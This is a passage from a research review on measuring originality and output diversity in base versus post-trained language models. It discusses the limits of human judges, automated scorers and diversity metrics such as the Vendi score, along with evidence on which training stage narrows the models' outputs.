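The experts were two psychology graduate students with experience of creative writing. They gave higher ratings to stories that differed more in meaning from the other stories written for the same three words. Non-experts gave lower ratings to such stories and higher ratings to stories with more distinct words. Ismayilzada and colleagues conclude that non-experts can mistake linguistic complexity for creativity. This may be right, but the analysis pools stories by people and models. The models' stories were wordier and more alike, so any judge who preferred them for some other reason would show much the same pattern.

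The two groups also differed in how much they read. Both experts read all 431 stories, while the 96 non-experts read about 14 each. The phrase "in the heart of the" appeared 33 times in the models' stories, whereas no five-word phrase appeared more than twice in the people's. An expert would surely have noticed this repetition, but someone who had read only 14 stories might not have. Some of the gap between experts and non-experts could therefore come from how much they read, and the study had no group of non-experts who read every story to test this.

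Experts do not reject all AI writing, however. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 experts with graduate training in creative writing and 516 college-educated general readers to choose between passages by trained writers and by AI, both imitating well-known authors. When the AI passages came from ordinary chatbots, the odds ratios for writing quality imply that experts chose them about 27% of the time and general readers about 57%. When the passages came from ChatGPT fine-tuned on an author's complete works, the figures were 58% and 70%.

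Fine-tuning a model that had already been through post-training was therefore enough to reverse the trained readers' verdict on quality. The readers were not asked to judge originality, and imitating a famous author is an odd way to show it. In the same study, general readers hardly agreed with one another about the quality of the chatbots' passages (a kappa of 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the trained readers). Averaging many such votes mostly cancels individual tastes and leaves whatever small preferences the readers share, which may be for clear and pleasant prose.

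Ordinary readers can also like one text more than another without finding it much more imaginative. Czech readers in *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025) liked AI poems clearly more than human ones, with average ratings of 2.0 and 1.4, but found them only slightly more imaginative, at 2.2 and 2.0.

Judges may also react to who they think wrote a text. In *Beauty Is Human* (2026), telling people that poems were by named poets instead of an AI program raised ratings by 0.81 points on a seven-point scale. Among people who were told nothing, those who thought a human wrote a poem rated it 0.89 points higher than those who thought an AI did. Hiding the source may therefore not make a comparison fair, because judges who recognise a chatbot's style in the tuned model's poems may mark them down for that reason alone.

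### Repetition is invisible one text at a time

Even an ideal panel of experts would miss repetition if they saw only one text from each model. If a tuned model always writes the same excellent poem about coffee, a hundred judges who each see it once will all rate it highly. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) argues more generally that scoring outputs in isolation cannot penalise a model for repeating a few answers, and that human evaluation has the same weakness.

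The poetry contest came close to revealing repetition, since it used five poems per model. In the appendix, which prints the coffee and sleep poems, all five of Llama-Instruct's poems about sleep open with "Softly". Three of its five coffee poems open with "Rich aroma fills the air", the other two open with "Steaming cup, aromatic delight", and all five contain the words "Lifting fog". No two of the base model's poems on either topic share an opening. (The paper credits two of the coffee poems to different tuned models in different places, but this does not affect the base model.)

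None of the contest's three questions covered this repetition. It may still have affected the answers, because a judge who has seen "Softly" twice may find the third poem less original. The originality wins could then partly reflect low output diversity in the tuned models, as well as any difference between individual poems.

Researchers could use two groups of judges to measure the originality of individual texts separately from the variety across texts. The first group would see one text from each model per prompt and rate each text's originality. The second would see a batch of texts from each model, all written for the same prompt, and either say which batch is more varied or sort the texts into groups that share an idea.

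Judges need to read fairly large batches of a model's outputs to notice repetition. Suppose a model uses one particular plot 30% of the time and otherwise never repeats itself. A judge who reads two of its stories has a 9% chance of seeing that plot at least twice. With ten stories, the chance is 85%.

In *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (2025), raters compared two sets of generated images side by side and judged how diverse they were in a specific attribute. Specifying the attribute would matter for stories too, since ten stories can have different characters but the same plot.

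Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, tested for repetition with only two stories per model. Judges read a reference story and two others written for the same prompt, then chose the one whose narrative was more like the reference. When one came from the same model as the reference and the other from a different model, people chose the same model's story 89% of the time. They would be expected to choose it about half the time if the model neither repeated itself nor had a recognisable kind of plot. When the reference and one of the other stories were by people and the third was by a model, they chose the model's story 73% of the time, so they usually found the human reference more like the model's story than like the other human story.

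These percentages come from only 18 and 11 sets of stories, with two judges for each set. Thennal D K and Hatzel used automated methods for their larger comparisons, which included Olmo 3 after each stage of post-training. They left out the base model because it did not write coherent stories or keep to the word limit. Any batch comparison with a base model faces this difficulty, so judges would first have to remove the texts that fail the task, as with the base models' DAT lists, and then compare equal numbers of the rest.

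A search found no CAT study from 2025 or 2026 in which experts judged matched base and tuned models. The closest is *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), which collected stories from OLMo 2 and Mistral models at the base, SFT and DPO stages, plus a final stage for OLMo 2. Each version wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts, all in the same plain format. The judges were language models, but a panel of writers could judge the same stories. The four versions of OLMo 2 produced at most 80 stories per prompt, or about 13,000 words, which an expert could read in an afternoon.

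## Can automated scorers replace human judges of originality?

Studies of language models often produce thousands of outputs, far more than a panel of experts could read, so many researchers score them with a program. The best programs rank answers written by people in roughly the same order as human raters do, but this agreement is not enough to make them reliable for comparing a base model with its tuned version. If a program gives higher scores to one model's style, the results will show a difference in originality where there is none. Programs have made this kind of error when comparing a tuned model with people.

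### Three kinds of scorer

The simplest scorer for the Alternative Uses Task (AUT) measures the semantic distance between the object and the proposed use, calculated as one minus the cosine, as in the DAT. *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality* (Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shovel and the use "fling tennis balls for a dog to chase". The angle between their vectors is 68 degrees, which has a cosine of 0.37, so the distance is 0.63.

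This score can make an irrelevant answer look original. Suppose one person suggests grinding a brick into pigment and another suggests using one to renew a passport. If the embeddings of these answers are 72 and 85 degrees from that of "brick", their distances are 0.69 and 0.91, so the passport answer scores higher. A human rater might give the pigment answer 5 out of 5 and the passport answer, which wouldn't work, 1.

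*Breaking Homogeneity* (Moon, Cho and colleagues, 2026) asked a model for unusual uses of objects after giving it descriptions of imaginary people. In one condition, made-up words replaced many of the real words in the descriptions. The model copied some of these into answers such as "shield from nasnorn rain", and the nonsense raised every distance-based score until the researchers deleted it. Base models often produce broken text too, so semantic distance could make them look more original than they are.

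Another approach is to fine-tune a language model on human ratings so that, given an object and an answer, it predicts the rating people would give. Ocsai is a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on 27,217 AUT answers from nine datasets. Its best result is the .81 correlation with human raters mentioned earlier, while semantic distance reaches only .20, according to Domanti and colleagues. Open Creativity Scoring, the website that hosts both methods, now recommends Ocsai for new work and labels semantic distance "legacy". A fine-tuned scorer can learn to give the passport a low score, provided its training data includes enough irrelevant answers.

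An LLM judge needs no such training. The researcher describes the scale in a prompt, often with a few rated examples, and asks a general-purpose chatbot for a score. The same method works for poems and stories, and the judge can rank a whole batch instead of rating each text separately.

### How closely do LLM judges agree with people?

*How do Humans and Language Models Reason About Creativity?* (Laverghetta, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025) tested two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, on students' solutions to practical problems such as traffic congestion. At least three experts had rated the originality of each solution. The models' ratings correlated with the experts' combined score at .60 and .67, rising to .74 and .76 when the prompt included three rated examples. Ratings by individual people with science or engineering degrees correlated at only .44 without examples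 and .47 with them.

However, GPT-4o-mini rarely gave a 5 and rated most solutions a 2. Such scores can still correlate highly with human ratings, but they do little to distinguish an outstanding idea from a good one.

The models' ratings also distinguished poorly between different qualities of a solution. Laverghetta and colleagues asked for separate ratings of how uncommon, remote and clever each solution was. People's ratings of these qualities correlated with each other and with originality at between .45 and .67. The models' ratings correlated much more strongly, at up to .99 when the prompt included examples.

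Moon, Cho and colleagues checked their judge, Qwen3.6-27B, on 139 AUT answers that two people had already rated. They measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and around 0 for none. On originality, the judge's agreement with the average of the two raters was .57, while the raters' agreement with each other was .68. If the raters' agreement is taken as the ceiling, the judge reached about 84% of it. This slightly overstates the judge's performance, because an average of two raters is more reliable than either one alone. Against each rater separately, the judge averaged about 78% of the ceiling. On usefulness, it reached only 58% of the ceiling even against the raters' average, so it may not be good at catching irrelevant answers.

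LLM judges also did well on the 90 human-written poems described earlier, which came from venues of differing prestige. Sawicki and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o rank the poems in batches of 15. The models' scores for creativity and innovativeness correlated with venue prestige at .67 to .77, compared with .38 for ordinary readers' novelty ratings. Ranking helped because the models overused the middle category when they classified poems one at a time.

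But a poem's venue reflects what editors like, which is not the same as originality, and the models may have seen some of the magazine poems in training. The published averages also suggest that the models were mostly judging quality. The leading magazine's poems scored highest both on innovativeness, for which the models were asked how unlike other poems each poem was, and on similarity, for which they were asked the opposite.

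If a judge's originality score partly reflects general quality, whichever model writes more polished text will tend to score higher. Tuning could then appear to increase originality just by improving the writing.

On the 48 expert-rated stories from *Art or Artifice?*, LLM judges did much worse. *Curiosity-Driven LLM-as-a-Judge for Personalized Creative Judgment* (Bannihatti Kumar, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5 on five of the experts' yes-or-no questions about originality and flexibility. GPT-5's answers correlated with individual experts' answers at only .24, even when the prompt included an example of the same expert's judgment, and it answered "no" too often. Small models fine-tuned on the experts' judgments reached .52 to .61. Those figures may overstate how well the models would do on new stories, because the published formula for one of their inputs uses the expert's written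 explanation of the verdict, which wouldn't be available.

The story test was harder than the poetry test. GPT-5 had to match individual verdicts from experts who agreed only moderately with one another, while the poetry judges had to recover three broad groups from scores averaged over many batches. The story test is also more relevant here, since language models wrote three-quarters of the stories and none of the poems.

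LLM judges can also score originality far too high. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), an LLM judge gave every AI-written story a perfect score for originality, even though authorship was hidden. It gave human stories lower and more varied scores. Such a judge cannot compare two models, because both get full marks. By contrast, the judge in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) labeled most of the plots unoriginal.

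### Is the error the same for both models?

A scorer does not have to be accurate to compare two models fairly, as long as its average error is the same for both:

difference in scores = difference in human ratings + (average error on tuned outputs − average error on base outputs)

If a scorer rates every output half a point too high, the errors cancel when tuned and untuned outputs are compared. If it overrates only the tuned outputs, it will show a half-point gain that human raters would not see. Collecting more outputs does not remove this error, because only random errors average out.

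An automated scorer can agree closely with human judges and still misjudge model outputs. Testing it only on human answers does not measure its errors on model outputs. Testing it on both can still hide those errors if the results are reported as a single correlation.

The closest evidence comes from Domanti and colleagues, who reused 4,813 answers about a shoe and a fork from their earlier comparison of ChatGPT-4o, a tuned model, with students. Two trained raters had scored the answers without knowing who wrote them. Domanti and colleagues then scored them with Ocsai, ChatGPT-4o, and CLAUS, a scorer fine-tuned on 136,621 rated answers in 12 languages. They also scored a shortened version of each answer that kept only its core idea. For example, another study shortened a description of a shoe filled with sand, pebbles and a toothpick rake to "Portable Zen Garden".

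The table shows average originality on a scale from 1 to 5. The students' figures are simple averages of the published means for the more creative and less creative halves of the group.

| Scorer | Full answers: students | Full answers: ChatGPT-4o | Core ideas: students | Core ideas: ChatGPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 2.04 | 1.99 | – | – |
| Ocsai | 2.66 | 2.87 | 2.63 | 2.77 |
| CLAUS | 3.03 | 3.31 | 3.03 | 3.02 |
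| ChatGPT-4o | 2.72 | 3.49 | 2.41 | 2.06 |

All three programs rated ChatGPT-4o's full answers as more original than the students', but the human raters did not. Ocsai's scores correlated with the human ratings at .59 for the students' answers alone, but at only .28 when ChatGPT-4o's answers were included. A researcher who relied on the usual figure of .81 would not have expected this much disagreement with human raters.

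The human ratings are an imperfect standard because 94% of them were exactly 2, so they cannot show much difference between two groups. Still, they do not support the large lead that ChatGPT-4o gave its own answers.

### Longer answers or a familiar style?

Much of that lead came from elaboration. When Domanti and colleagues cut the answers down to their core ideas, ChatGPT-4o's average score for its own answers fell by 1.43 points, while its average for the students' answers fell by about 0.3. CLAUS's scores no longer favoured either group.

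Domanti and colleagues conclude that the programs no longer scored machine answers above human ones after this control. That is too strong for Ocsai, since ChatGPT-4o still leads by 0.14 in the table. Their conclusion rests on the more creative half of the students, who scored higher than ChatGPT-4o. But they chose that half using each program's own scores, which gives those students a built-in advantage. Earlier studies they cite also have conflicting results for Ocsai. One found that allowing for length greatly reduced the extra credit it gave to ideas people wrote with ChatGPT's help, while another found that it still scored machine answers higher after they were cut to the core idea.

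It is also unclear how much of the elaboration effect is a mistake, because detail can make an idea more original or show that it would work. The human raters did not score the core ideas, so the study cannot show how much credit people would give for the extra detail.

*Do LLMs Agree on the Creativity Evaluation of Alternative Uses?* (Al Rabeyah, Góes and colleagues, 2024) tested another concern, that LLM judges favour their own writing, and found no sign of it. Four chatbots each wrote 75 uses for everyday objects, then judged all 300. The prompts asked for five-word answers, which largely removed differences in length. The judges agreed well with one another, with an average rank correlation above .7.

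However, all four judges were tuned models. If they shared a bias toward the style of tuned models, each would have rated the others' answers as generously as its own, and the study could not have detected the bias. The study also had no human ratings. It measured the judges' accuracy by whether they gave higher scores to answers from prompts that asked for more creativity.

LLM judges could plausibly favour tuned style because most of them have been through preference tuning themselves. If human preferences were used to train both the judge and the tuned model towards the same kind of prose, the judge may score that prose too highly. But a scorer can make a similar error without preference tuning. CLAUS is built from XLM-RoBERTa, an older model that was never tuned as a chatbot, and it still favoured ChatGPT-4o's full answers.

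All of these biases are risks in comparisons between base and tuned models, but none has been established there. There is good evidence that some scorers give higher scores to more elaborate answers, but it comes from comparing ChatGPT-4o with students. If a base model suggests using a brick as a "doorstop" and its tuned version explains how to wedge the brick under a heavy door, this bias would favour the tuned model. If the base model rambles, the bias could favour the base model. Semantic distance is more likely to favour the base model, because it gives higher scores to irrelevant and broken text. Two scorers could therefore rank the two models in opposite orders on the same outputs.

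### A direct test

To test whether a scorer is fair, researchers could have people rate a mix of answers from several base models and their tuned versions, without telling them which model wrote each answer. They would run the scorer on the same answers and subtract each answer's average human rating from its score. If the scorer is fair, this error should average about the same for base and tuned outputs.

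This would not need a huge number of ratings. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, 200 answers of each type would measure the difference in average error to within about 0.16 points, with 95% confidence. That assumes independent answers, so researchers would need more answers if a tuned model kept repeating the same few ideas.

Researchers could also use the test result to correct a larger study. Suppose a scorer rates thousands of tuned outputs 0.30 points higher than base outputs, but the test shows that it overrates tuned outputs by 0.25 points more than base outputs. The corrected gain is 0.05, which is too small to distinguish from zero at this level of precision.

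The human raters would have to use more of the scale than those in the study by Domanti and colleagues. Asking them to rank small batches might help, as it did for the LLM judges of poetry. They should also rate whether each answer is relevant, and score some answers both in full and reduced to their core ideas, to show how much people share the preference for detail.

Researchers would need to repeat the test for each new kind of task. Moon, Cho and colleagues found that the judge that did fairly well on AUT originality did poorly at rating the quality of replies to open-ended requests. On 750 replies, its rank correlation with the average of about 25 human ratings was only .16, although two halves of the human panel correlated at .62.

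## What do diversity metrics capture, and what do they miss?

Diversity metrics score a batch of answers to the same prompt, giving a higher score when the answers differ more. They can therefore detect repetition that a judge who reads one text at a time cannot notice. But answers can differ in their words, their meaning or the claims they make, and most metrics cover only one of these. Tuning more than tripled the variety of Olmo 3's stories by one common metric but reduced it by almost two-thirds by another.

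### How the metrics work

The simplest metrics count words. For a batch of answers,

distinct-n = number of different n-grams / total number of n-grams

A score of 1 means that no run of n words appears twice anywhere in the batch.

To compare meanings, researchers calculate the mean distance between the answers' embeddings. They use the DAT formula, but apply it to whole answers instead of nouns and don't multiply by 100.

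The Vendi score, which Dan Friedman and Adji Bousso Dieng introduced in 2023, estimates how many effectively different answers a batch contains. A program makes a table of the cosines between all pairs of answers, with 1s on the diagonal where each answer meets itself. It divides the table by m, the number of answers, and finds its eigenvalues, which describe how the batch spreads out over independent directions of meaning. There are m eigenvalues and they add up to 1, so the formula can treat them as shares:

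Vendi score = exp(−[sum of λᵢ × log λᵢ])

where λᵢ is an eigenvalue, and an eigenvalue of zero adds nothing. If all the answers are identical, one eigenvalue is 1, the rest are 0, and the score is 1. If every pair is at right angles, each eigenvalue is 1/m and the score is m.

The table applies the three formulas to batches of four answers to a request for an unusual use of a brick. Both the answers and the cosines are invented. The cosine is 0.8 between any two of the door answers, 0.4 between any two different answers that begin "Use it as", and 0.1 between the pigment answer and the door answer.

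| Batch | Answers | Distinct-2 | Mean distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One idea, four wordings | Prop a door open; Keep doors from closing; Make a heavy doorstop; Wedge it under doors | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.80 |
| Four ideas, one wording | Use it as pigment; Use it as ballast; Use it as currency; Use it as percussion | 0.50 | 0.60 | 3.26 |
| Two ideas, each given twice | Use it as pigment (twice); Keep doors from closing (twice) | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.99 |

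Distinct-2 gives a perfect score to four wordings of the same doorstop idea. Mean distance correctly gives that batch a low score, but it cannot separate the batch with four ideas from the batch with two, because the large distance between the two ideas offsets the zero distance between exact copies. The Vendi score does separate them, because it is computed from the eigenvalues of the similarity matrix, which are 0.55, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15 for the four ideas and 0.55, 0.45, 0 and 0 for the two. It is still not a count of ideas, since the doorstop batch contains one idea but scores 1.80 because its four sentences have slightly different embeddings.

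A fourth kind of metric uses a classifier to determine whether one answer entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. Batches with more contradictions score higher. This can detect differences that barely affect the other metrics. "The butler killed her" and "The gardener killed her" share most of their words and probably have similar embeddings, but they contradict each other if they describe the same murder.

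### More varied words, more similar stories

Karouzos and colleagues used all four kinds of metric on Olmo 3. For each prompt in WritingPrompts, a collection of story ideas, they sampled 16 stories from the base model and from tuned versions. They removed the long reasoning that one tuned version, Olmo 3 Think, writes before its answers, and measured only what remained. Their word-based metric resembles distinct-n but divides the number of different n-grams by the number expected from random draws. This adjusts for length, since even an inventive text repeats phrases like "of the" if it is long.

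| Metric | Base model | Olmo 3 Think |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical diversity | 0.23 | 0.80 |
| Mean embedding distance | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Vendi score (out of 16) | 6.9 | about 2.6 |

A researcher with only the first row would report that tuning made the stories far more varied. The second and third rows support the opposite conclusion, that the model went from about seven effectively different stories to fewer than three. On the entailment metric, however, Think scored 1.12. Scores above 1.0 mean that contradictions outweigh entailments, so its stories still made incompatible claims.

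Karouzos and colleagues conclude that tuned models use varied phrasing for the same content. The doorstop batch shows how that can happen, but the rise in lexical diversity may instead result from the sampling temperature. Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at 0.6, although Olmo's developers recommend 1.0 for the base model. At low temperatures, base models often repeat the same sentence over and over. A story like that contains few different n-grams, even if no other story in the batch resembles it. The base model's 0.23 could therefore reflect repetition within stories rather than between them. Counting only the n-grams that two or more stories share would settle this.

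The embedding result may also miss differences that appear late in a story. The study used the embedding model all-mpnet-base-v2, which cuts off its input after 384 tokens, according to Chen, He and colleagues (2026) in *One Model, Many Modes*. Unless the researchers split up longer stories, the distances describe only the first page or so, and stories that begin alike and then diverge would look more similar than they are.

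The entailment score is the hardest to interpret for fiction. If a heroine is 30 in one story and 40 in another, the stories contradict each other, but few readers would call that variety. Think's score also stayed above 1.0 on questions about contested values, but Karouzos and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the model was expressing several viewpoints or just being inconsistent.

The fall in embedding distance is the best evidence among these results about whether the stories became more alike, because this measure compares whole passages. The study calculated the Vendi score from the same embeddings, so that score is not independent confirmation.

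### The Artificial Hivemind

Most work with these metrics examines tuned models on their own. The best-known example is *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), the source of the Hivemind benchmark mentioned earlier. Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to chatbots. They chose 100 of these and sampled 50 answers to each from more than 70 models, at a temperature of 1. They report 25 of the models in detail.

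In 79% of cases, the average cosine similarity between a model's answers to the same request was above 0.8 (a mean distance below 0.2). Answers from different models were also similar, with average cosine similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two models from the Qwen family both answered "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

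Whether a cosine of 0.8 is high depends on the baseline. Jiang and colleagues report that answers to unrelated requests have cosines of 0.1 to 0.2, and describe this as only a reference for the scale. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that any sensible writer's answers to the same request would be more similar than that, because two answers about the same iPhone case have to share a topic and much of their vocabulary. They used answers from 43 of the original models to measure a stricter baseline, the similarity between answers that express different ideas in response to the same request. They separated the ideas in two ways, by clustering the embeddings and by having a language model label each answer's main idea.

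The median cosine similarity between answers with different ideas was 0.72 by the first method and 0.70 by the second. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. Two answers may therefore score above 0.8 even when one compares time to a river and the other compares it to a thief.

Some of the effect remains, since Jiang and colleagues report that 61% of answer pairs had a similarity above 0.8 even with a sampling method intended to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for pairs of different ideas. The ratio is rough because the 61% appears to come from a chart of average similarities per request, not of individual pairs.

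Schaeffer and colleagues also checked the study's most striking example. Jiang and colleagues had made a two-dimensional plot of 1,250 metaphors about time and found two visible clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". When a language model labelled the metaphors in 2,150 answers from the original set of models, 90% contained a river and only 3% involved weaving. In 750 answers from 15 newer models, the figures were 81% and 14%. Among those that offered just one metaphor, 85% used the river, so two picked at random would both use it about 72% of the time.

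The two-cluster description was wrong, and correcting it makes the models look more repetitive on this prompt. But repetition is unusually easy to find with this prompt, because metaphors for time were among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

The evidence lacks a baseline of people answering the same requests. Comparing time to a river goes back at least to Heraclitus, so perhaps most people would choose it as well. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowd workers but abandoned it as a baseline because they suspected that a language model had written most of the answers.

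*Artificial Hivemind* cannot show what effect preference tuning had. Jiang and colleagues list pretraining data, alignment and contamination among the possible causes of the repetition they found, and leave distinguishing between them to future work.

### Comparisons with people and with base models

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) compared 20 leading models of the time with human writers and found that the models, as a group, produced significantly less variety. Larger models were often less varied than smaller ones from the same family.

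*NoveltyBench* also avoids the problem of interpreting a cosine, because it counts different answers instead of averaging distances. According to *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025), which uses the benchmark, the benchmark's creators labelled 1,100 pairs of outputs. The metric then sorts k answers to a prompt into groups of equivalent answers and counts the groups. The three batches of brick uses would score 1, 4 and 2. As with rarity scoring for the AUT, the difficulty is deciding which answers count as the same.

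Some of the prompts, such as a request to roll an imaginary 20-sided die, involve no creativity. A model that always rolls a 14 lacks variety, but we can't infer much about its poems from that.

Two papers from 2024 compared tuned models with less-tuned versions of the same models. The models are now old, but this design addresses the question more directly than comparing models with people. In *Creativity Has Left the Chat*, Behnam Mohammadi found that tuned Llama 2 models spread their probability over fewer next tokens than the base versions did. The tuned models' outputs also formed distinct clusters in embedding space and tended to drift towards the same few answers. These models had been through both SFT and RLHF, so the result does not isolate the effect of preference tuning.

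In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Sonia Murthy, Tomer Ullman and Jennifer Hu tested whether models reproduce the variation in concepts across a human population, such as differences in the colours people associate with a word and in how similar they think two concepts are. They simulated a population of individuals with each model and compared the variation within each individual to the variation across the population. No model matched human diversity, and preference-tuned models generally showed less of it than versions with instruction tuning alone. That comparison is more direct evidence about preference tuning, but it did not measure originality in stories or ideas.

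### Do the metrics match human counts of ideas?

A metric is more convincing if it agrees with people who read the whole batch and count the distinct ideas. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues tested this in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026), using ten batches of 20 one-sentence hypotheses on questions such as why the stars might be disappearing from the sky. People wrote some batches, models wrote others, and people who had first seen a model's ideas wrote the rest. Three annotators, who did not know the source, grouped the hypotheses that expressed the same idea.

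The number of groups had a rank correlation of .92 with both the Vendi score and a measure closely related to mean embedding distance, but only .39 with distinct bigrams (distinct-2). The table shows averages for three of the sources.

| Source of the 20 hypotheses | Ideas counted by people | Vendi score | Distinct bigrams |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 7.50 | 6.06 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.83 | 1.82 | 0.44 |
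| Ten models with assigned personas | 7.17 | 5.46 | 0.91 |

This result supports the use of embedding metrics and provides a human baseline, which the Hivemind study lacks. In 20 attempts, GPT-5.4 produced about two distinct ideas, while 20 people together produced seven or eight. If some of the people secretly used a chatbot, the true gap is probably larger.

However, ten batches is a small sample. If the batches are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval is roughly .68 to .98 for a correlation of .92, and −.34 to .82 for a correlation of .39. Distinct bigrams did detect GPT-5.4's repetition, so word counts can catch severe cases, but they were worse at ranking batches that were all fairly varied.

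The texts were also easy for an embedding model to represent, since each was one coherent sentence with one main idea. A story has characters, a setting, a plot and a tone, and an embedding combines them into a single list of numbers. So the result for hypotheses doesn't guarantee that the metrics would match human counts of plots.

### Do the metrics agree with each other?

Chen and colleagues compared diversity metrics on longer texts, using 5,809 batches of ten answers each from three tuned models on creative and mathematical tasks. They scored diversity with embeddings, an LLM judge, and L-uniqueness, the phrase-matching measure behind the Creativity Index. For L-uniqueness, they used the other nine answers in the batch as each answer's reference corpus.

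Across individual batches, the rank correlation was .65 between embeddings and phrase matching, .55 between embeddings and the judge, and .39 between phrase matching and the judge. This moderate agreement seems to arise because the metrics measure different things, not because they are noisy. When Chen and colleagues repeatedly split the prompts into random halves, each metric gave almost the same ordering of models, tasks and sampling methods in both halves.

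Phrase matching also stops distinguishing between batches once their answers no longer share long phrases, even if the answers still share a plot. Its scores were already near their maximum for batches that the judge rated 2 or 3 out of 5, whereas embedding distance kept rising up to a rating of 5.

The LLM judge is an unreliable standard for settling these disagreements. Five LLM judges that scored the same outputs agreed less about diversity (.39) than about quality (.59) or novelty (.65), on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The study's main judge was the most lenient about diversity, scoring it 0.6 to 1.2 points out of 5 higher than the other four did. Chen and colleagues did not compare any of the metrics with human ratings.

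### Sensitivity to the embedding model, length and style

The choice of embedding model affects diversity rankings fairly little. Chen and colleagues recalculated diversity with three embedding models, and the averages for each combination of model, task and method correlated at .87 to .98. Agreement with the LLM judge varied more, from .52 to .67. But a fixed threshold such as 0.8 does not carry over between embedding models, because each has its own typical distances.

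Length is a more obvious risk when comparing base and tuned models, whose answers often differ greatly in length, but the evidence is fairly reassuring. Karouzos and colleagues report that output length did not explain which Olmo 3 versions were more diverse. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared several wordings of a request for a metaphor, the wording that increased embedding diversity most also produced the shortest answers.

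That experiment also suggests that embedding metrics can overstate gains in the number of distinct ideas. Telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery raised the effective rank of the pooled answers from 44 to 120. Effective rank, like the related Vendi score, estimates how many directions the embeddings use. But when a language model labelled the main idea of each answer, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, and the rise was not statistically significant. Much of the extra diversity may have been in wording and imagery. However, the labelling may have missed some new ideas, because the share of answers it could not classify roughly doubled.

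Style can also make answers look more alike even when their ideas differ, as when a tuned model gives every answer the same friendly opening and three-part structure. Schaeffer and colleagues tested for this by comparing answers to unrelated requests. The typical cosine similarity was 0.111 when both answers came from the same model and 0.109 when they came from different models, so a model's style has almost no effect by itself. Style could matter more when the answers share a topic, and they could not rule this out without human answers.

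None of these checks compared a metric with human judgments on a base model's creative writing. Checks of automated originality scorers have the same gap.

### Similar beginnings and similar moods

Readers also notice kinds of repetition that general-purpose metrics were not designed to find. Ten stories could share no phrases and be set on ten different planets, yet all open with a character waking up and end with a tearful reunion. Their embeddings might still be far apart because the settings and vocabulary differ so much.

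*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, examines two such patterns: how a story opens and how its mood rises and falls, or its emotional arc. Both became less varied during post-training, even with training methods designed to preserve diversity. The paper notes that earlier work had judged those methods by word-based and embedding-based metrics. A method can therefore appear to preserve diversity while the stories keep following the same emotional arc.

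The paper's preliminary explanation is that preference data may implicitly favor certain openings and story arcs, which the model learns to exploit and then exaggerates. This resembles typicality bias, except that the preference is for a story pattern rather than probable text. If the explanation is right, a model rewarded for varied embeddings could change the setting and keep the pattern that raters like.

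Measures of specific patterns, such as openings or story arcs, are useful because a reader can understand what has narrowed. But someone has to choose the patterns in advance, so measuring openings and story arcs would not reveal that a model names every hero Elara.

### Varied nonsense and varied clichés

A more basic limitation, which better embeddings would not fix, is that the metrics count irrelevant and broken output as diversity. Suppose a base model is asked for an unusual use of a brick and gives four answers: "Grind it into pigment", "Question 7: define photosynthesis", "Subscribe for more recipes" and a line of broken code. The answers share no words and have almost unrelated meanings, so distinct-2, mean distance and the Vendi score would all be close to their maximum. A tuned model that gave four sensible uses would score lower. Some of the diversity lost in tuning is irrelevant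 or broken output like this, so a fair comparison has to account for quality.

A varied set of answers can still consist entirely of familiar ideas. Building a wall, propping open a door, breaking a window and exercising with it as a weight are four distinct uses for a brick, but all four are common. A diversity metric compares a model's answers only with each other, so it cannot detect that they are common.

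The metrics also don't show what has been lost. Karouzos and colleagues point out that a model could keep a wide statistical spread while losing particular viewpoints, or look collapsed while keeping the viewpoints that matter most. Two tuned models with the same embedding distance of 0.20 might have lost quite different stories, and a reader would have to compare their stories with the base model's to find out which.

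## Which stage of training narrows the outputs?

A chat model has usually been through SFT, preference tuning and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. If its answers vary less than the base model's, any of these stages could be responsible, and so could the way researchers prompted and sampled the two models. Comparing copies saved after each stage is a better way to identify the cause. In Olmo 3, most of the loss of variety occurred during SFT, before preference tuning began, but a study of two earlier models from the same family found the steepest drop during DPO, a preference-tuning method.

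### Other differences between base and chat models

The table lists the main reasons, apart from preference tuning, why a base model and a chat model might differ in measured diversity.

| Difference | How it can mislead | Control |
|---|---|---|
| SFT data | The chat model may have learned a narrow style from its example answers | Compare copies saved just before and just after preference tuning |
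| Chat format | The model may have learned a stock style for text inside chat markers | Also give the tuned model the base model's plain-text prompt |
| Examples in the prompt | Base models often need sample answers, which they then imitate | Give every model the same examples, or none |
| Temperature | A lower temperature makes any model repeat itself more | Use one setting for all models, then repeat the test at other settings |
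| Length | Chat models often write more, and many metrics change with length | Compare outputs of similar length |
| Discarded outputs | Removing a base model's broken answers also removes some of its variety | Report how many were removed, and compare equal numbers of the rest |

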